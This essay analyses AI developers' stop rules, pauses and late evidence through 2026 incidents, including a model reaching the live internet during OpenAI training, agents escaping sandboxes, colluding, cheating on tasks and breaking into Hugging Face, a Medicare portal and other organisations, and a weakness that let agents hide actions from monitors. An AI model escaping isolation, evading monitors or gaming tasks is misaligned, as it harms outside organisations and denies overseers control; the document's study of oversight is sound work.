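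An automatic stop at the time of the alert, as fast as Control Room's, would have ended the run about 16 minutes after the model reached the chatbot. A 30-minute deadline would have ended it after about 46 minutes. The run actually ended after about 2 hours and 48 minutes. OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule a month earlier. If this alert had the highest priority, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. The proposed pause for unacknowledged alerts would have made no difference, because a person had responded within minutes.

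Staff who expect an automatic safeguard to stop a dangerous run may assume that a run is safe because it is still going. A plan should therefore include a manual stop in case the automatic one fails, and the developer should rehearse using it.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The 11 days appear to count from the first stop, so some of that other work may have paused for less time. According to Business Standard, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming of its systems before resuming. The company also decided not to resume training the model from the affected run, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

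The condition about the gap was specific enough to check, but the one about red-teaming was much weaker because OpenAI didn't say how much testing was required or which results would keep the pause in place. A company could meet its literal wording by running the tests, even if they found serious problems.

OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings. According to the company's account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, some of these weaknesses let agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI responded by patching software, tightening network restrictions, and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems.

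The main evidence for restarting was OpenAI's statement, also quoted by Asianet Newsable, that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. That doesn't rule out an undetected route that takes skill to use, or an easy route that monitors would detect. Neither possibility is reassuring, because the run in the incident continued for hours after monitors detected the activity.

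When OpenAI looked for similar cases, it also found that the monitoring system had rated some of them as less severe than expected. In some cases, the agent's requests had left the isolated environment, but the reviewing process treated its failure to obtain useful information as evidence that it had not got out. A developer that relies on monitoring to make up for imperfect isolation should correct such errors, then test the monitor on new cases before restarting.

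OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

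The restart was defensible because OpenAI had closed the known gap, barred live internet access during frontier training and abandoned the model involved. Outsiders still had to take its word that the repairs worked and had no chance to object before training resumed.

A better condition would include an estimate of what the testers had missed. Suppose two red teams work separately, and one finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. If each weakness is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, since both teams are likely to miss the ones that are hardest to find. Before restarting, the developer could require the estimated number remaining to fall below one and have an outside team repeat the attacks that had succeeded.

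### Does a promise to pause bind a company?

A developer loses little by following a stop rule for an hour, but a promise to halt development for months is much harder to keep because competitors may overtake the developer. Anthropic had promised such a pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it weakened the commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

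Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one company could leave less careful developers to build the leading models. This argument is strongest when a rival is close behind and the pause would be long.

The case against the change is that the new condition removes the promise when it is most needed. If two companies are level in the race, neither has a significant lead, so neither would have to pause, however dangerous its models were. Competitive pressure is also why a promise was useful. Employees and governments that relied on the original promise have less reason to trust the next one.

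A company is unlikely to keep a promise to pause if it believes that pausing will hand the market to a reckless competitor, so an unconditional pledge may give false reassurance. But a promise to pause if the company is far ahead is weaker than it needs to be. The company could instead promise to pause if named rivals accept the same limit and let outsiders check compliance. Two companies in a close race could both make and keep that promise.

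In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz suggests a less formal approach. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, he wanted Anthropic to hold back new versions of its largest models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. Anthropic would be using its lead to make it easier for both companies to be cautious. He did not ask for a public commitment, because an agreement between competitors could raise legal problems.

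Companies sometimes slow down even without a firm promise to do so. OpenAI tightened its controls in June 2026 as its models approached the highest risk level for biology, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. The August and September pauses also show that the company will accept some delay. But these measures were all fairly short or limited, so they are weak evidence of whether it would stop for six months while a competitor continued.

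### When the people who pay for delay judge the evidence

The manager of a training run loses time and money if the run stops, while much of the harm from a breach falls on people outside the company. In the earlier calculation, a real breach counted as a loss of 100 points and a needless pause as a loss of 1, so it made sense to pause at a 1% chance that the alert was real. If only 5 of the 100 points fall on the training team, the team benefits from pausing only when that chance is above 1/6, or about 17%. At a 10% chance, an honest team that considered only its own losses would continue when it should stop.

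The same pressure can bias how people read the evidence. A team with a deadline may examine a bad result for errors but accept a good one without checking it. The developer can reduce this bias by applying the same checks to good and bad results, and by having someone without a stake in the launch decide which results to discard.

OpenAI's September guidelines recommend holding the senior managers of a training run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. According to IT之家, the aim is to make training teams pursue safety themselves. This accountability would make the managers' losses from a breach more like everyone else's, but it could also encourage them to classify an incident as minor, so someone else should assign its severity.

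Mowshowitz would count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. That seems right, because otherwise a company could record no incidents in a month when the same barrier stopped 50 escape attempts by its model. He would also extend veto power to the board and technical staff, so that it does not belong to a single level of management.

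Staff outside the training team face a smaller version of this conflict when they use the model, because they want their tasks finished. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that can pause a long internal session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alert was false. Leaving the decision to the user works well when the user can see that the action is harmless and would bear most of the consequences of a mistake. If the action could affect other people or the company's security, a second person should decide.

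OpenAI's published process leaves some uncertainty about who makes the hardest decisions. In November, OpenAI wrote that it requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, but said only that the determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. A contingency plan should state when review with such a group is compulsory.

### What safety cases and outsiders can add

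A safety case makes it easier to tell when a developer should stop, because it sets out what has to be true for the work to be safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie that argument to a given context in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, so a safety case for running a model on isolated computers does not justify giving the model access to a company's source code.

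OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The incident showed that the model could reach the internet. OpenAI then had a clear reason to stop, even though the model had done no known serious damage, because the argument for continuing no longer held. In the contingency plan, developers should treat the failure of any important safety-case assumption as a trigger, and name a person to check whether each assumption still holds.

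A false assumption is easier to deal with than a missing one. Mowshowitz worries about such lists and does not think OpenAI's full guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. The guidelines partly address this by asking for dissents and pre-mortems, in which staff imagine the run has gone wrong and work out why. Reviewers should read the dissents and pre-mortems before approving the run.

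An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside the company with access to its models and records. They could have seen in September that an alert was open and the run was still going, while a reviewer who received a report weeks later could only criticise the delay. The evaluator also needs independence, so the company should not be able to end the contract over an unwelcome finding, or to block the finding's publication except to protect details that would help attackers.

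It is harder to decide whether evaluators should be able to stop a run themselves. They would be less influenced by the launch date, but they might know less about the system and would not bear the consequences of needless stops. A reasonable compromise is to let them pause the run briefly, perhaps for 48 hours, during which the company's board has to answer their objection in writing.

An auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules. For example, an auditor could take a random sample of 50 top-priority alerts and compare the time of each alert with the time of the decision. If staff had met the 30-minute deadline in all 50, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of missed deadlines would be about 6%. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the model is aligned, so they can do this even when experts disagree about the danger.

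Law can compel a company to act when persuasion fails, but existing rules do not cover every stage equally. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. It says the framework's risk processes apply to covered models released externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. The September incident showed that a training run can do harm before anyone deploys the model, so lawmakers who want enforceable stop rules should explicitly include training.

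Some officials want stronger powers. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the case had legal merit. A court can order a company to stop when the company refuses to, but it will rarely know enough to decide within 30 minutes whether an alert is false.

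Making companies pay for the damage they cause could bring their incentives closer to the public interest. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that OpenAI treats training as something that must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a developer should train only if it can guarantee no interference with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference if the company could easily pay for the possible damage and did so. A company cannot pay in full for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds its assets, so it needs a limit on that risk before training starts.

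## What to do when the answer comes too late

Stop rules and contingency plans fail when an answer comes too late, meaning after the last date on which it could have changed what the developer did. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, slow studies need to start earlier, and if nobody acted on a warning, the developer needs a rule about who must respond.

### When the study outlasts the model

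In 2025, developers did not know whether their models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of this question. From June 26 to August 22, 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

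Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a completion rate 2.6 times as high with AI. But people with the models got further through most of the steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

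Hong and colleagues published these results on February 18, 2026, almost 34 weeks after the trial began. The participants had not used GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released that month, or Claude Opus 4.6, whose assessment Anthropic reported that month. The results also came too late for two decisions on the same question. Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 a month before the trial began, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with similar precautions three weeks into it. The results do not show that either company was too cautious, because they do not rule out a substantial effect.

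The laboratory work took only eight of the 34 weeks. A developer that pays for such a study could ask for a count of successes within days of the last session and leave the full analysis for later. Early figures may contain mistakes, but a developer choosing between general and restricted release can often use a rough answer.

A late study can also make the next one faster. Other researchers can reuse its tasks and definitions of success, and the results of the internet-only group will probably stay useful longer than the results for particular models. The trial also showed that the 2025 models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials in one task. A developer can check within days whether a new model still makes such errors. If it doesn't, the developer should stop treating the 2025 result as reassurance.

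### When a warning exists but does not decide

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, reinforce their anger and doubts, and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the update. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and it gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns.

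By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weak evidence, because people may like a model that flatters them. Suppose, as an invented example, that an update has a 20% chance of being too flattering, and that a small user test gives a good result for 95% of flattering updates and 80% of sound ones. A good result then raises the chance of flattery to 23%. If expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of flattering updates but only 15% of sound ones, their unease raises it further, to 54%. An expert's doubt can therefore be more informative than a measure of popularity, even if the doubt is vague and the measure is precise.

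After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user tests looked good. It also began adding tests for flattery to its launch process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase for some updates.

Someone will feel uneasy about almost every update, so letting any tester veto a launch would stop many good ones, and testers might start keeping their doubts to themselves. A better rule would give an experienced tester the right to delay a launch briefly, perhaps for three days, while the developer turns the doubt into a specific test. For GPT-4o, the developer could have asked both versions to comment on the same bad plans and counted how often each one praised them. If the test found no problem, the developer could launch the update and keep a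 written record of the doubt.

### When nobody asks

Sometimes a developer already has the evidence but has never looked at it. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching its own cyber tests for similar behaviour. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

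The records had therefore held the answer for about three months, and finding it took about a day. Someone could have checked even faster, before the first test, by trying to reach an outside website from the test environment.

Random sampling would probably not have found the incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would have needed to read about 55,000. Searching every record for a specific sign, such as contact with an outside computer, is a much better way to find events this rare.

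Even the full search left out a set of test sessions, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in those sessions, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Developers can reduce the risk of such gaps by comparing the list of runs they searched with an independent list, such as records of the jobs run on their computers.

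OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face breach also found that an internal agent researching medical spending had entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on June 19, Australian time, and retrieved some data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* compiles the dates from government documents. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, 54 days after it happened, and on September 10 it emailed the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

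Both companies searched their records because of an incident elsewhere. A developer should instead keep a list of questions and check its records for answers at regular intervals, even when nothing seems wrong. A weekly search for contact with outside systems would have cut Anthropic's three-month wait to little more than a week. The list will not include dangers nobody has imagined, so the developer should add a question whenever another company reports a new kind of incident.

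### When the model is already in use

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it or Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, criticizes the order for giving no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company obeyed the order but objected that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent legal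 process based on technical evidence.

The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models on July 1, though Mythos 5 initially returned only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that many could identify the same flaws and all could reproduce the demonstration.

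Anthropic nonetheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. It made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards
- to tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
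- to work towards a common, voluntary safety standard for the industry

Anthropic does not describe these commitments as conditions for lifting the restrictions. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports only that the government lifted them after the company added safeguards.

On this evidence, the suspension prevented little harm, since anyone who wanted the same help could have used an older model. But the evidence comes from Anthropic's account of its own product, and officials had reason to want an independent check. They could have asked for a temporary block on cybersecurity tasks while government testers compared Fable 5 with older models, and let people keep using Fable 5 for everything else.

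Anthropic acknowledged at launch that no safeguard was likely to be perfect, so it could expect someone to bypass this one. A developer in that position should decide before release how serious a bypass must be to trigger each response. After the suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The scores would be more useful if they were tied to actions. For instance, the developer might have to add a new filter within two weeks if the total is low, and block the affected tasks immediately if it is high.

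The developer also needs to be able to restrict the model in part when an answer comes late. If it can switch the model off for one type of task, one group of customers or one region, it does not have to choose between leaving the model alone and withdrawing it from everyone.

### What OpenAI could have known before the Hugging Face breach

Before the July 2026 breach, OpenAI did not know whether its isolation would hold or whether its models would attack an outside company. The first question had an answer by late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report on the breach give the main dates.

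| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | Time until the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet, without permission | About six weeks |
| June 27 | Staff traced a security alert to a cyber test and advised that it did not have to stop | 14 days |
| July 5 | Another alert revealed that someone had taken control of an internal system, which OpenAI then took offline | 6 days |
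| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests after making repairs | 4 days |
| July 11 | Agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems | |
| July 19 and 20 | An alert led OpenAI to the activity, and it connected this to Hugging Face | |

The second question was harder, but some evidence already existed. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents in other work had used Hugging Face users' credentials without permission on May 13 and May 26. OpenAI has no evidence that those events led to the July breach, but the events did show that its models might misuse other people's accounts to complete a task.

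The restart on July 7 was the last good opportunity to use what the team had seen in May, and the agents regained internet access the next day. OpenAI had repaired the faults it knew about, but the leaders handling the incident did not understand how significant the agents' communication was. Before the restart, OpenAI should have required someone to ask every team that worked with the models whether it had seen them get past their limits.

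According to Business Today, OpenAI's new monitoring gave more than 30 hours' warning when the company replayed the breach. That is encouraging, but a replay makes a safeguard look more effective than it would be in a new incident.

Replaying an old incident can overstate how well OpenAI's monitor will catch future ones, mainly because OpenAI knew what to look for. It acknowledges that while investigating the breach it used hindsight to make the monitor better at catching the types of behaviour involved. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of incidents that resemble past ones and 50% of those that don't. If half of future incidents are of a new kind, the monitor will catch about 73% of all future incidents, but replaying an old one measures only the 95% rate.

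Replaying a recorded incident also doesn't show how agents would respond to the new monitor. Agents that knew about it might have written down less of their reasoning or tried to avoid the monitor. Replaying one incident doesn't measure false alarms either, since a monitor that raised an alert about every run would pass.

A replay also can't show that anyone would have acted on the alert. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the real breach and let the test continue. In September, its monitoring quickly caught a model that had reached the internet during training, but the run went on for hours. The 30 hours of warning in the replay are far less than the six weeks OpenAI had after its staff noticed the problem in May. Faster alerts would help, but acting on the warnings it already received would have helped the company more.

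OpenAI could test the monitor more fairly with the other incidents its review has uncovered. It could use half of them to improve the monitor and then, without further changes, run it on the rest, mixed with many ordinary runs. Staff who do not know which runs are incidents should decide what to do about each alert.

### How to find the last useful date

The last useful date for an answer is the decision date minus the time the developer needs to act on the answer. If a developer plans to release a model on June 30 and needs ten days to change who can use it, an answer that arrives after June 20 is too late for the release. The developer should compare the last useful date with a realistic estimate of when the answer will arrive, including the time to recruit people, analyse the results and check them.

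Both dates are uncertain, and studies more often run late than early. It helps to ask the researchers for a date they expect to meet nine times out of ten, instead of the date they hope for. For example, METR's outside investigation of Anthropic's incidents has an initial term of eight weeks, but the two organisations can extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. A developer with a decision due in nine weeks should not assume that such an investigation will be finished by then.

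One study can inform several decisions with different deadlines. A result that comes too late for the release may still arrive before the developer gives more customers access or settles the design of the next model. The developer should list these deadlines before it cancels a study for being too slow.

### An eight-week study and a release in five weeks

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in five weeks and needs one week to act on a test result, so the result must arrive within four weeks. A study of the model's dangerous abilities would take eight weeks if it began today. The developer would then need another week to act on the result, and would finish four weeks after the planned release.

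This example has the same outcomes as the earlier release example and the same 10% chance that the ability is present. The study is as accurate as the 95% test in that example. Benefits and harms again build up evenly, here over the 52 weeks after the planned release date.

| Plan | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Restricted release all year, without the study | 4.9 |
| Rely on an earlier study of the previous model | 5.5 |
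| Delay the release until the study is finished | 6.6 |
| Restricted release on time, then act on the result | 7.0 |
| Start the study four weeks earlier | 7.2 |

Starting earlier gives the best result because the developer has the answer for the whole year. It is too late to do this for the current model, but the developer can schedule an earlier study for the next one. Researchers would then have to test an unfinished version, so if later training changes the model substantially, the developer also needs a shorter check of the final version.

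Relying on the previous model works only if someone has already studied it. The developer also has to leave a margin by treating a moderately worrying score for the old model as a warning about the new one. The table assumes that this catches 90% of dangerous new models but wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones. If it caught only 85%, a new model would still have a 2.3% chance of being dangerous after a clean result on the old one, which is slightly too high for general release. Using the old study would then be no better than restricted release without it.

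Delaying release by four weeks leaves 48/52 of the 7.2 points of benefit. Staged release, which gives selected users the model while the study continues, adds 4/52 of the 4.9 points from restricted release. If the study overran by another four weeks, staged release would lose about 0.2 points and delay would lose about 0.6.

Releasing the model in stages is therefore the best remaining choice in this case, provided that the restrictions hold and the developer can reverse the first stage. An earlier study of the previous model can still help the developer decide how many people to include in that stage.

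The developer should avoid releasing the model to everyone while it waits for the study. Four weeks of general release followed by a response to the study gives about 5.8 points if the harm builds up slowly, which looks tolerable, but about −11 if a dangerous model does all its harm in the first few days.

### What can still change after the decision

Changing access to the model is usually the fastest response available to a developer. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, and a company that has rehearsed a withdrawal may be faster. If a model is used internally, the developer can remove tools or permissions and let staff keep using it for less risky work.

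A developer can change its monitoring almost as quickly, because even after a late answer it knows what to look for. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began to require monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Notification is urgent because others may be able to reduce the harm even when the developer cannot. The Medicare portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent entered it. OpenAI took 54 of those days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, and the Australian agency took the portal offline five days later. Part of that five-day delay arose because OpenAI sent its report to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for about 36 hours.

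OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Kwon also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach by itself. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed another case, in which agents had taken over a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it. Anthropic contacted the organisations in its first three incidents three days after identifying them, though it had far fewer records to check than OpenAI.

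An early notice may be wrong and can waste the recipient's time. The developer can limit this by writing privately, separating what it knows from what it suspects, and giving a date for the next message. It should also confirm that a named person has read the notice. If the developer wants to check the facts first, three days would be a reasonable limit, since the affected organisation can often check its own systems faster than the developer can.

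Reviewing past records shows whether the problem has happened before, but it can be expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised processors. At that rate, three months would cost about $45 million. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations as a result, so the review has found problems that its normal monitoring missed. The early part of such a review would be more useful if reviewers searched first for activity that could still be causing harm.

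A review is possible only if the records still exist. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for customers who use Fable 5, partly to study ways around the safeguards. That is long enough to investigate a recent bypass, but too short for an incident that took 54 days to find. Keeping everyone's conversations for longer would increase the harm from a leak. A developer could instead keep detailed records of its own tests for a year or more, and keep only limited records of the most important actions in customer use, such as connections to outside systems.

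A late answer can also change how a developer trains and tests its next model. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the kind of cheating that later contributed to the Hugging Face breach. It locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and began building training tasks that reward a model for stopping safely when a task is impossible. It also found that 198 of the 898 problems in the test had never been solved by any model. Those problems accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Before its next test, a developer can look for problems that no model has solved, then remove them or give the model a permitted way to report that it is stuck.
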